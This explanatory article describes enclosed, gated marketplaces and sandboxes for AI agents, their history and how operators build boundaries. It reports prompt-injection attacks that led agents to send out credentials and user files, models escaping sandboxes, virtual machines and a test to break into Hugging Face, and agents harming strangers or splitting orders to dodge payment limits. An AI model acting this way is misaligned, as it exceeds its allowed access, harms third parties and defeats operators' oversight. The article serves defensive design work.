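# Enclosed, regulated online environments for AI agents

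## What an enclosed environment for AI agents is

An enclosed environment for AI agents is a digital setting where AI systems work behind a technical barrier, overseen by a body that is responsible for the setting and can remove them from it. Some researchers propose such settings as an alternative to letting agents act anywhere on the internet. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, which are software that lets it take actions such as running code, browsing, making payments and sending messages. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives buying goods online as a typical task for an agent.

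### One purchase in two settings

Suppose a dental practice tells an agent to reorder 40 boxes of gloves, for no more than $300, by Friday. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. On the open web it searches, reads a dozen sellers' pages, picks one, fills in the order form and enters the practice's card number. Sellers built those pages for people, so the agent has to imitate a person pointing and clicking. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) described this limitation in the shopping agents of the time. Nobody has vouched for the seller, and a page may contain text meant to steer any agent that reads it. If the agent orders 400 boxes, or pays a shop that doesn't exist, the practice can dispute the charge with its bank. But the web is an open environment, which means that no central authority governs both the buying agent and whoever runs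 the site it deals with.

The same agent could instead buy in an enclosed market run by, say, a trade association. The association is the operator, the body that can admit, limit, stop or expel agents. Sellers get in by proving which company is responsible for their agent. The buying agent cannot browse, but it can ask the admitted sellers' agents for quotes in a fixed format, accept one and release payment. A technical barrier, the boundary, separates the market from everything outside it. A channel is any route by which information, money or commands can cross the boundary or pass between agents. Only a few channels cross the boundary, and they carry the practice's instruction and money in and a delivery order out. Each of these crossings has a gateway, a controlled point where the operator's software checks, limits, records or refuses traffic. The payment gateway can hold anything above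 $300 until a person at the practice approves it, so the order for 400 boxes would stop there.

In the enclosed market, somebody can check an agent before it trades and stop it afterwards. But a seller's agent can still exaggerate the quality of the gloves, the association may run the market carelessly, and the practice now sees ten sellers instead of thousands.

### The definition and its neighbors

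The definition has four parts: a boundary, an operator responsible for what happens inside, entry conditions and enforced rules. Each part depends on the others. Without a boundary, an agent can go elsewhere to finish what the rules forbid. Without entry conditions, an expelled agent can return under a new name. The rules also have little effect unless an operator enforces them.

Engineers already use a smaller kind of enclosure called a sandbox, an isolated computer or process in which one agent's actions run. A sandbox can be a component of a larger environment. The glove market, for example, might run each agent in its own sandbox. A sandbox alone has a boundary, but no conditions of entry or rules about how agents treat one another. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) also warns that advanced agents may defeat sandboxes designed for traditional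 software. It proposes that interfaces show users the "health" of a sandbox, such as its age and any sign that activity has leaked out. It acknowledges, however, that a poor metric could convince people that a broken sandbox is sound.

A regulatory sandbox, which has little in common with a technical sandbox except the name, is a legal scheme for trying out a product under a regulator's supervision. A lender could use one to test an AI credit adviser on real customers over the ordinary internet, without any technical isolation.

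A simulation for testing can look exactly like the glove market from the inside, with the same sellers and prices. But its orders and money are pretend, and only a record for the researchers leaves it, whereas orders in an enclosed environment are real. An agent may pass through a simulation before entering an enclosed environment. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect that high-risk sectors may require agents to go through a sealed test setting before they do real work, and that low-risk sectors may not.

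Commercial platforms are harder to tell apart from enclosed environments, because many of them also restrict access. Rothschild and colleagues use the phrase "agentic walled gardens" for ecosystems in which a dominant firm restricts which agents may deal with which. Meta, for example, launched free service agents for business pages in March 2025 that only users of Meta's own platforms could reach. Chaffer, in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web*, treats the dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity as a similar contest, between platforms that set their own rules for agents and open protocols that would let agents carry their identity from site to site. A firm that only keeps rivals' agents out does not meet the definition, because it has taken on no duty over what the agents inside do to each other or to anyone else. Some walled gardens may do more, and Rothschild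 and colleagues list screening out fraudulent agents and insuring customers against an agent's mistakes among the possible benefits. A platform that did both, and could stop an agent in the middle of a task, would meet the definition whatever its commercial motive.

### Two hard cases

A company's internal network of agents meets the definition too, but only if the company watches its edges. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. Under "singular governance" one organization sets every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the medium the agents share. Under "federated governance" several organizations send agents into a shared setting on agreed terms, as in the glove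 market. In open environments there is no central authority. An internal network is the singular case. It has an operator with complete reach, rules that the operator can enforce in software, and an entry condition so simple that it is easy to overlook: the company deploys every agent itself. (Where a vendor runs the underlying model, Reid and colleagues count vendor and company as jointly deploying one agent.)

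A firm's network of agents may stop being enclosed where it meets customers. Suppose the firm builds an agent to answer customers' questions, assuming the customers are people, and a customer sends an agent to ask them. The system now includes an agent that the firm does not govern, even though the firm's own code hasn't changed. Reid and colleagues caution that the system can then fail in the ways that federated and open settings fail. Whether the network counts as enclosed therefore depends on whether the customer chat works as a gateway that treats whatever arrives as coming from a stranger, which a chart of the firm's own agents wouldn't show.

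A second problem is that some firms probably have an agent network that nobody decided to build. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen one deliberately connect different agents across business functions through explicit protocols, but employees' separate assistants could already interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. A firm that cannot list its agents is poorly placed to act as an operator.

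A social network for agents that anyone can join, such as Moltbook, is not an enclosed environment, even if it has an owner and a page of rules. Open sign-up means it has no meaningful entry conditions. A bigger problem arises if each agent runs on its owner's computer, with access to the owner's files and passwords, and visits the site only to read and post. The company behind the site can then delete the agent's account, but it cannot stop the agent or see what it does next with something it read there. Checking identities at sign-up would fix the first problem but not the second, because the agents would still run outside the site, which contains only their posts.

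### Permeability, and why open is the default

Enclosure comes in degrees, and Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, offer the most useful vocabulary for describing them. They study the "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. This sandbox is much larger than the engineer's, and at the extreme it is not enclosed at all. They classify such economies by origin and permeability. An economy may originate by design, or it may arise spontaneously as people adopt agents for their own separate reasons. Its permeability is how far events inside and outside it can affect each other.

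The dimensions vary independently. A laboratory market with play money is designed and nearly impermeable. The glove market is designed and permeable at a few chosen points. An economy could also arise spontaneously and still be largely impermeable, if humans and AI systems found it awkward to transact with each other. In the remaining combination, spontaneous and fully permeable, agents take part in the existing human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading toward something close to this.

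Their reasoning is that organizations are deploying agents in many fields at once, and common standards make it easy for those agents to interact, so an agent economy can emerge without anyone planning it. These standards include Agent2Agent, for communication between agents, and the Model Context Protocol, for connecting agents to outside tools. The economy's permeability depends on everyone's choices, and no single actor controls it. One firm can wall off its own agents, but if its competitors don't follow, the economy as a whole stays about as permeable as before, and the cautious firm has probably lost some business. Making the whole economy less permeable requires many parties to act together, and until they solve that collective action problem, it stays permeable by default.

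Tomašev and colleagues present this default as a working assumption, not a quantified forecast, and the later evidence is mixed. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted kept their outward-facing agents on tight scripts, which doesn't much resemble a vast and porous agent economy. But Reid and colleagues also describe consumers' agents beginning to use services that companies had built for human customers, a development that no one designed and no risk committee had to approve.

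Rothschild and colleagues argue instead that an open "web of agents" would need large-scale coordination on standards, discovery and trust, while walled gardens would be a natural extension of today's app stores. If they are right, the default might be a handful of private enclosures. Both accounts may well be true, because a walled garden restricts who may enter, while permeability is about what passes between the enclosure and the outside economy. A walled garden that takes real card payments and ships real goods will pass shocks on to that economy however strictly it controls entry.

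Tomašev and colleagues have in mind a shock something like the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers generally trace to automated trading. A crash of that kind would cost people money in a permeable market but not in a sealed one. A fully sealed market would be useless, because its users want results outside it, but an operator can reduce permeability without sealing the market. One suggestion is a currency that only agents use, with human oversight when it is exchanged for ordinary money. This would partly insulate high-frequency trading between agents from ordinary money. The more of the economy that runs through agent markets, however, the less remains outside them for the insulation to protect.

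After describing such economies, the same group recommended a particular kind in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They start from the possibility that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, will first appear as a "patchwork" of coordinating specialized agents, none of which has general abilities on its own. Testing agents one at a time would miss this kind of general intelligence, so they propose impermeable or semi-permeable agent markets with auditing, reputation management and oversight of transactions.

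### Earlier enclosures

The idea is at least thirty years old, and people have had quite different reasons for it.

Thomas Ray, a tropical biologist, wanted to enclose programs in a reserve where they could evolve freely. *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) asked thousands of computer owners to donate spare processor time to Tierra, a system in which short pieces of code copy themselves, mutate and compete. On a single machine, evolution tended to stall because a program of twenty to sixty bytes that copied itself quickly would beat anything more elaborate. Ray hoped that more complex programs would succeed on a large network, where the available processor time would vary as owners slept and woke. Useful programs could leave the reserve only after breeders had tamed them and removed their ability to reproduce.

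Tierra was strictly contained. Its organisms ran on a virtual computer, a machine that exists only as software, and their code was inert data to any real computer. The Tierra program, which did not itself evolve, carried the organisms' messages only to other Tierra installations. Ray planned hard caps on each organism's traffic, and charges for network access if the caps proved too weak. Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project. To reassure skeptics, Ray compared Tierra to email, arguing that the people who write emails are beyond control and sometimes malicious, but their messages are harmless because they are just data. This last point does not hold for agents that run on language models, which may act on a message as an instruction even though the mail program handles it as data.

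Telescript, a programming language from the company General Magic, came much closer to the modern idea. It was designed for commerce. White (1996), in *Mobile Agent White Paper*, described an electronic marketplace in which a customer's agent would travel, as running code, to a seller's computer and do its business there. This reduced network traffic: White calculated that deleting n old files from a distant server by remote commands takes 2(n+1) messages, whereas an agent needs only one trip to the server. But the seller's computer would be running strangers' programs, and most of Telescript's design deals with that problem.

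An agent occupied a "place", such as a ticket shop or a flower shop, and places under the same management formed a "region". To enter a region, an agent had to prove its "authority", the person or organization it represented, so no agent could be anonymous. A "permit" set out which instructions the agent could execute and its allowance of lifetime (in seconds), size (in bytes) and computation. The system blocked forbidden instructions and destroyed any agent that exceeded its allowance. The agent's own authority, the place and the region could each issue a permit, and the agent could do only what all three allowed. An agent had to share its allowance with any agents it created, so it could not get around the limits by creating more.

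In White's worked example, a shopping agent goes to a warehouse and waits there for a price to fall. It can read the catalog but cannot change a price, and it reserves a tenth of its allowance for the trip back. The example has a boundary, an operator, entry conditions and enforced rules. General Magic kept the language proprietary, which was one reason for its commercial failure, so the design was never used by the large number of strangers it was meant for.

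The philosopher Luciano Floridi took his idea of enclosure from robotics, where a robot's "envelope" is the three-dimensional space it can reach. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, Floridi (2011) used "enveloping" to mean shaping a space so that a machine of limited abilities can succeed in it. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates without understanding them because it has a closed box in which hot water and fixed racks are enough. Factories shape spaces for industrial robots in the same way. Floridi worried that people may end up adjusting to spaces that suit the machines.

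*AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) turned this explanation of why machines succeed into a condition for accepting them. Robbins argues that people don't need to know how an opaque system reaches its outputs if it works inside a suitable envelope, but that drawing the envelope requires knowing the system's training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. For the glove buyer, someone can list every kind of input the agent will receive in the enclosed market, while on the open web the list would have to include any text that anyone might publish. Robbins adds that an envelope can itself be unethical, for instance if making roads safe for driverless cars meant banning cyclists from them.

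Floridi's later work distinguishes constitutive rules from constraining ones, which Massimo Durante explains in a Syndicate symposium using chess and football. The rules of chess are constitutive because they generate all the legal moves. The rules of football are constraining, since people can kick a ball however they like and the rules make some kicks fouls. A market in which agents can only submit, accept or decline a quote resembles chess. If agents instead bargain in free text under a list of prohibitions, the market resembles football, and someone must decide when a prohibition has been broken.

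*What rules?* (Gahnberg, 2021) offers a scheme for classifying what rules for AI agents can act on, though Gahnberg did not build an enclosed environment. Following a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the paper describes any artificial agent by its performance measure (what counts as success), its environment, its actions and its percepts (the information it receives). Governance consists of rules about these properties. Volvo's trial of self-driving cars in Gothenburg was limited to 50 kilometers of road, which was a rule about environment. Twitter allowed bots but forbade them to like tweets automatically, which was a rule about actions. Privacy law restricts percepts by keeping some personal data from the software that targets advertisements. Efforts to ban autonomous weapons target the performance measure.

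In the glove market, the operator controls the environment by deciding which sellers to admit, the actions by offering only a few commands, and the percepts by replacing web pages with fixed-format quotes. The dental practice and the company that trained the model mostly set the performance measure, so an agent with valid credentials can be admitted even if its goal is badly chosen.

Gahnberg also calls the example rules "aspirational" until someone has checked whether agents obey them. The poker site Full Tilt required players to make their own decisions without help from artificial intelligence, but terms of service alone do not stop bots from playing. A site can help enforce a ban on automated likes by adding a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block programs and let people through.

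## Choosing what to enclose and what may cross the boundary

To decide what to enclose, an operator can list the tasks that agents will do, list every channel each task needs, and estimate the worst loss that could come through each channel. The operator then closes each channel, puts a gateway on it, or leaves it open. Starting from the tasks helps operators resist the temptation to connect an agent to everything in advance so that nothing delays it later.

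### Tasks first, then channels

The first step is to rule out tasks that don't need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organizations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including scrapping low-value processes. A dental practice that buys the same 40 boxes of gloves every month, for example, could set up a standing order instead of using an agent. The paper also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

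The "low-risk" rule is harder to apply than it looks because a task's risk depends heavily on the channels that come with it. One of the Directorate's examples is a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Scheduling meetings is low-risk work, but that much access means the bot is no longer low-risk. The operator may therefore have to return to the first step after working through the second.

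The list of channels has to cover what comes in as well as what goes out. A web search sends out a short query and brings back text that may contain instructions to the agent. Shared storage is also a channel, as Reid and colleagues show with a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. A second agent, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four of them spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. An operator that had listed only the chat would have missed the shared storage that kept the error going.

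The list can also go out of date during a task. An agent that can follow links or add tools may open an unplanned channel, for example when the other party suggests moving to a different messaging service. Reid and colleagues call this "substrate escape" and cite a demonstration in which security researchers induced an agent to set up a new chat connection and take messages from a bot the researchers controlled. So the operator needs to list the channels an agent could open as well as those it starts with. The usual remedy is an allow list, with the software refusing any destination or tool the operator has not approved.

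### Estimating the worst loss

For each channel, the operator then estimates the worst that could go wrong. This includes the worst that anything reachable from the channel can do, so considering only the channel's purpose can easily make the estimate too low. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to an organization's finance system, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a tool in the agent's workflow whose own function is minor and nearly harmless, and gains the use of all the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. This risk is a good reason to keep the agent that reads incoming messages separate from the agent that makes payments.

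Losses are also worse when nobody can undo them. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has committed its organization to a deal with another organization, its own organization cannot reverse the deal alone and has to rely on the other side's cooperation, a contract's dispute process or the courts. In their example, a buyer mistakenly authorizes an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, notices partway through several days of negotiation, and cuts the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes the deal above the new figure. The buyer now has a dispute with another company, whereas a mistake within one company could be fixed by correcting the accounts.

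An agent can cause losses to people who have had no dealings with it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate reported that an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. An operator that counted only its own losses and its users' would have missed this one.

The operator can use the estimates to sort the channels. It can leave a channel open if the worst loss is small and easy to reverse, as with reading a product catalog. It should close any channel that no task needs. It should also close any channel whose worst loss it could neither bear nor repair, unless it has very good grounds to trust a gateway to prevent that loss. The remaining channels get gateways. The Directorate recommends widening access in phases and withdrawing it after failures, so most channels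 should start closed, and the operator should expect to repeat the sorting.

### Sealed, gated and open designs

These decisions give the whole environment one of three broad designs. A sealed environment has no channels to the outside, a gated one has a few controlled channels, and an open one lets agents reach whatever they can.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues write that a fully sealed market would robustly protect against a powerful system's capabilities getting out and against such a system manipulating the outside world. However, it would be less economically realistic, since its agents would never deal with the real economy. For both testing and operation, they prefer a gated design in which the operator defines and monitors every input and output channel. Their market would be separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure.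 Outside data would enter through vetted interfaces, and people would verify payments, messages and code execution before these affected real systems.

The gated design faces what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. An agent market has economic value because it can affect the world, but any way it does so could also cause harm. For example, an agent that can order 40 boxes of gloves for a dentist can also order 400. Tomašev and colleagues have a far more capable system in mind, and they fear leaks that cascade into catastrophe. They expect human checks on important actions to be necessary but perhaps insufficient, because such a system might manipulate the reviewers or send them more than they could review.

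The leakage problem can't be solved completely, because a channel that could carry no harm could hardly carry a useful result either. But restricting a channel can reduce harm more than it reduces usefulness. An order form that accepts only a product number, a quantity up to 50 and an address already on file keeps most of the value of a free-text order and removes much of the danger. Gating works well for tasks like this but badly for tasks where the agent needs freedom to be useful, such as negotiating an unusual contract, because each restriction that prevents harm also makes the agent less useful.

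Tomašev and colleagues don't claim to have found the right balance. They propose building and testing several market designs, beginning with narrow, well-defined uses. They also suggest dividing a market into sub-markets, so that an agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach an agent that holds data. A single environment could then be nearly sealed in one part and quite permeable in another.

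### Who is able to close a channel

An operator can only close channels that it controls, and here the three governance settings that Reid and colleagues distinguish make a practical difference.

An organization that runs every agent can close any channel on its own authority. Much of its work concerns the channels between its agents, where errors spread. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain prose that leaves out the departure city and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form, the two blank fields would have stopped the booking.

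When several organizations share a framework, each can restrict its own agents, but changing a shared channel requires an agreement or a decision by the platform's operator. Whether a channel is open, gated or closed therefore depends partly on contract terms. Reid and colleagues suggest common message formats, agreed meanings for words such as "delivery" and "authorise", and a waiting period before a transaction becomes final. No participant has a reason to act against some harms. For example, if sellers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high by watching one another, the sellers gain at their customers' expense, so the framework has to impose monitoring on everyone.

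In an environment that nobody governs, no one can close a channel on behalf of everyone else, and Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as a possible adversary. An organization then has three options. It can stay out, tightly restrict its own agent's operating scope, or adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation and deal with others who have adopted them. The infrastructure for the third option is largely immature.

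Locking down means giving the agents so few tools that they cannot do consequential harm, even acting together. The organization also sets narrow goals, often as a standard operating procedure, and may restrict the agent to answers that it can support from an approved body of documents. Testers then attack the agent, playing both a hostile customer and the agent's own model trying to get past its limits. Reid and colleagues' examples include the shopping assistant of Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, and agents that turn customers' claims documents into structured data. A locked-down agent is much less general, so the approach suits simple, high-volume work that needs a little more flexibility than ordinary software has. Its great advantage is that it requires nobody else's cooperation.

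Many organizations lock agents down to get them through conventional risk assessment, which requires a full list of a system's activities before anyone approves it. Nobody can write that list for a general-purpose agent. According to Reid and colleagues, many agent projects therefore never get past the experimental stage, and the usual way to get one approved is to narrow the agent until someone can write the list. The alternatives they raise are to approve each plan an agent proposes or to let the agent build up a record, as an apprentice does. They note that the comparison with an apprentice is limited because nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable.

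### A worked example: outbound email

Email is a hard case because it is useful, costs almost nothing and can reach nearly anyone. In December 2025 the AI Village's agents received the goal of doing "random acts of kindness". According to the project's own account, quoted by the open-source software news site It's FOSS, they took this to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. Several recipients complained, and Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, was furious. Gizmodo reported that Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, accepted that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the value of watching how agents pursue open-ended goals. Email access turned a seemingly low-risk goal into a nuisance because it let the agents write to strangers who had never agreed to hear from them.

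Suppose, for illustration, that a market handles 10,000 tasks a day and its agents send 500 outbound emails. The emails add $5,000 of value a day through benefits such as quicker answers about late deliveries, but they also bring an expected loss of $10,000 a day from fraud, leaked customer data and mistaken promises. The operator can have people review all 500 emails for $1,000 a day, or $2 each, which prevents 80% of the loss.

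| Email channel | Value | Remaining loss | Review cost | Net per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | $5,000 | $10,000 | $0 | −$5,000 |
| Closed | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reviewed, stopping 80% of the loss | $5,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | +$2,000 |
| Reviewed, stopping 30% of the loss | $5,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 | −$3,000 |

If review stops a share *s* of the loss, the net daily value is 5,000 − 10,000(1 − *s*) − 1,000. Closing the channel has a value of zero, so review is better than closure only if it stops more than 60% of the loss.

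The last row of the table is the most likely to mislead an operator. Review that stops 30% of the loss improves on the open channel by $2,000 a day. A manager who compares the figures from before and after review began will judge it a success and keep it, even though the market would be $3,000 a day better off with no email at all. Any review that stops between 10% and 60% of the loss is better than no review but worse than closing the channel. The right comparison is with closure, but an operator that has never closed the channel may not think to make it.

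The 80% figure is also questionable. At $2 a message, a reviewer who costs $40 an hour has three minutes for each one, and people who approve messages all day tend to read them less carefully over time. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never hold up a good message. At 80%, some errors of this kind are tolerable, since review could destroy up to 40% of the channel's value before closing the channel became the better choice.

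Instead of reviewing emails, the operator could gate them by allowing only fixed templates sent to existing customers. Suppose this keeps $3,000 of the value and cuts the expected loss to $500. The net is then $2,500 a day, slightly better than with good review, and the gate doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

### Where expected loss misleads

Very different dangers can have the same expected loss, because it is an average. A loss of $10,000 a day could come from 100 bad emails that cost $100 each, or from a one-in-10,000 chance each day of a single $100 million disaster. In the first case, the operator finds out within a day that the channel loses money. In the second, the open channel appears to earn $5,000 every day, for an average of 27 years before the disaster. If the operator has only $5 million to lose, its own expected loss is just $500 a day, so leaving email open is profitable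 for the operator while other people carry nearly all the risk. Where the possible loss has no clear upper limit, the average may be meaningless. This is why the procedure starts with the worst possible loss, and why the operator should use expected values only to choose among channels whose worst loss it could survive and make good.

Averages also hide the risk of many losses happening at once. If 500 agents run on the same model, the emails they send are not 500 separate risks, because one flaw can affect all of them at the same time. Using different models helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If an operator uses one model to check another's messages, the checker will probably miss some of the errors that matter most.

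Often nobody knows the probabilities. Organizations have little reason to publish their agents' failures, and public databases mostly record the dramatic ones, so the $10,000 in the example would in practice be a guess. An operator can still work out how wrong the guess would have to be to change the decision. If review costs $1,000 and stops 80% of the loss, it is the best of the three options as long as the true expected loss is between $1,250 and $20,000 a day. Below that range the operator should leave email open, and above it the operator should close it. If the true loss could easily be twice the guess or more, the case for review is weak. The flat rule of using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is cruder than this calculation, but it doesn't require an estimate of the expected loss.

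The calculation also assumes that the loss through one channel doesn't depend on the others. Agents that pursue a goal hard may break this assumption by finding whichever channel is still open. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed limit, and recommend limits that change and are hidden from the agents. In the glove market, where the payment gateway holds anything above $300, an agent trying to buy 400 boxes could place a series of $290 orders.

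Closing a channel can fail in the same way. Suppose the operator shuts off email but leaves a free-text box for delivery instructions, and half of the expected loss moves there. Closure then costs the market $5,000 a day, the same as leaving email open did. The operator therefore has to estimate the losses for all the channels together, and redo the estimate each time it closes one.

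## Building the boundary

An operator that closes a channel needs software to keep it closed, even when the agent tries to get through. An instruction in the agent's prompt is not enough. Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, two Microsoft engineers, wrote *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) after their agent had worked on live systems for a year. They assume that an agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either by mistake or because someone has fed it malicious text, and warn that any control within its reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed."

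A barrier outside the agent's reach also works the same way whatever caused the problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) distinguishes careless or malicious users, misbehavior by the model itself, and outside attackers. If a password never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there in any of these cases. Anthropic adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Its own models have sometimes left a sandbox just to finish a task.

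### Confining the code

The innermost layer is process isolation. Any program that an agent starts runs as a process under the computer's operating system, and the core of that system, the kernel, handles every attempt to open a file or send data. Under process isolation, the kernel blocks attempts that a preset policy doesn't allow, so an agent can, for example, edit files in its own folder but not delete files in another. The process still runs at close to normal speed, but it shares the kernel with everything else on the computer, and a flaw in the kernel could let it escape. Some products also have a built-in way to bypass this layer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a process outside the sandbox determines whether to apply the restrictions to each command, and a persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user can cause a command to run without them.

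A container goes further by giving the agent its own file system, network settings and list of running programs, so it normally can't see the rest of the machine. The operator can create a container for one task and delete it afterwards, along with anything the agent left in it. Containers take a little time to start, and some software won't run in the stricter kinds. Ordinary containers also share the machine's kernel. Anthropic's chat product reduces the danger of sharing it by using gVisor, which puts a second kernel, itself an ordinary program, between the agent's code and the real one. A container's protection also depends on its settings. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, warns operators never to give an agent access to the service that manages the machine's containers, since that amounts to control of the whole machine.

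A virtual machine is a complete simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that runs the simulation. Running a virtual machine takes memory and time because a whole operating system has to start up. The hypervisor also has to simulate devices such as disks and displays, and each one adds code that may contain a flaw.

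In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who found that an OpenAI model with strong hacking skills could break out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine, and who concluded that such a machine cannot contain a modern agent of this kind. The tester also tried a minimal virtual machine designed for security. According to a passage from the test that a reader posted under Schneier's entry, the agent froze that machine but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time.

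Anthropic reports that standard hypervisors and containers held up in all its products, while the parts it had built itself failed, and it advises others to be wary of custom components. Its findings come from ordinary use and from flaws that people reported to it, whereas the tester had a skilled model attack the machine. An operator should follow both pieces of advice by choosing established isolation software over its own, picking the established option with the fewest features, and switching off whatever the agents don't need. For the most dangerous work, it could give each agent a separate physical computer, which is expensive but leaves no shared hypervisor to attack.

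### Files and credentials

An agent needs files to work on, so the operator has to give it access to some. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can reach only the folders that its user selects. Its permission for a folder can be read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. Limiting access to selected folders protects the rest of the computer, but a task will stall if it needs a file that the user didn't think to share.

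Everything in the shared folder remains at risk, and the files can also harm the agent. A document may contain hidden instructions, and if the agent saves them in its notes, it will read them again every time it starts. Anthropic expects this danger to grow as agents keep more material between sessions.

An operator that receives files from strangers should also have the boundary running before it opens any of them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that had the same basic cause. The program processed material from a project folder before asking the user whether to trust that folder, so whoever had prepared the folder could act before the user agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making the program wait for the user's consent before processing such material.

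Microsoft has built file and network restrictions of this kind into Windows. It introduced them to developers in June 2026 (*Windows platform security for AI agents*, 2026) and had made them generally available by October (Millward, *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, 2026). The company's *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026) gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent needs to change the site's files, and it may need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site works. Without a boundary, it might change those settings to finish faster, and break the site. To use execution containers, a developer lists the files and network destinations the job requires, and Windows chooses a suitable type of container to enforce the list. The developer can put a single tool or the entire agent in the container. The list stays outside the container, so the agent cannot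 add to it.

Someone still has to choose which permissions go on the list. If the list omits something the agent needs, the job fails and the developer will be tempted to allow everything. A list that permits too much leaves the agent able to do damage even when Windows enforces the policy correctly.

Credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens that give their holder access to another system, need stricter treatment than other files. An agent often needs that access without needing the credential itself. CoSAI recommends that the agent send its requests without credentials through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that adds the credential before forwarding each request.

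In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher sent an employee a friendly request to run a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told Claude to read the employee's credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defenses were little help because they rely heavily on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach and blocking the outgoing message.

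Keeping credentials outside makes the proxy that holds them all a target, so the operator has to defend it well. CoSAI therefore also recommends credentials that work for one task and expire when it ends. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a fixed database password and a reusable network key made the damage worse.

An agent can still misuse a credential it never holds. CoSAI describes a consumer's agent that canceled a stranger's gym reservation, which seems to be the waiting-list incident the Australian Signals Directorate reported. The agent had legitimate access to the booking system, which didn't check whose reservation the agent was canceling. A sandbox can determine whether an agent reaches a system, but another control has to determine what the agent may do there. In the glove market, the payment credential could be valid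 only for the dental practice's own orders, up to $300.

### Network gateways

A network gateway normally enforces an allow list, which stops an agent from sending data to addresses the operator has not approved. This also prevents a good deal of useful work, because the agent cannot look things up on other sites. Someone also has to keep the list up to date.

Approving a destination gives the agent access to everything it can do there. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report about its Cowork product. Cowork's gateway allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product could not run without them. An attacker could plant a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The gateway let the files through because their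 destination was on the approved list.

Anthropic now suggests treating each address on the list as permission to use every function available there, whereas it had thought of the list as a set of places that were safe to contact. As a fix, it added a second check that passes a request only if it carries the token issued for that session, so an attacker's key no longer works.

The operator of the glove market could easily make the same mistake by approving a courier's whole website so that agents can track parcels. That would also approve the site's contact form, its page for uploading customs documents and its option to redirect deliveries. It would be better to approve only one kind of request, which sends a tracking number and returns a date. CoSAI extends the point to the connection between the agent and its own language model, which few operators would think of as a way out. If the model's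 provider offers web search through that connection, an agent with no other network access can use it to reach the internet.

An approval can also become outdated. An operator can inspect a tool installed on its own machine and lock its version, but the owner of a remote tool can change how it works at any time. Anthropic advises testing unfamiliar remote tools on fake data first.

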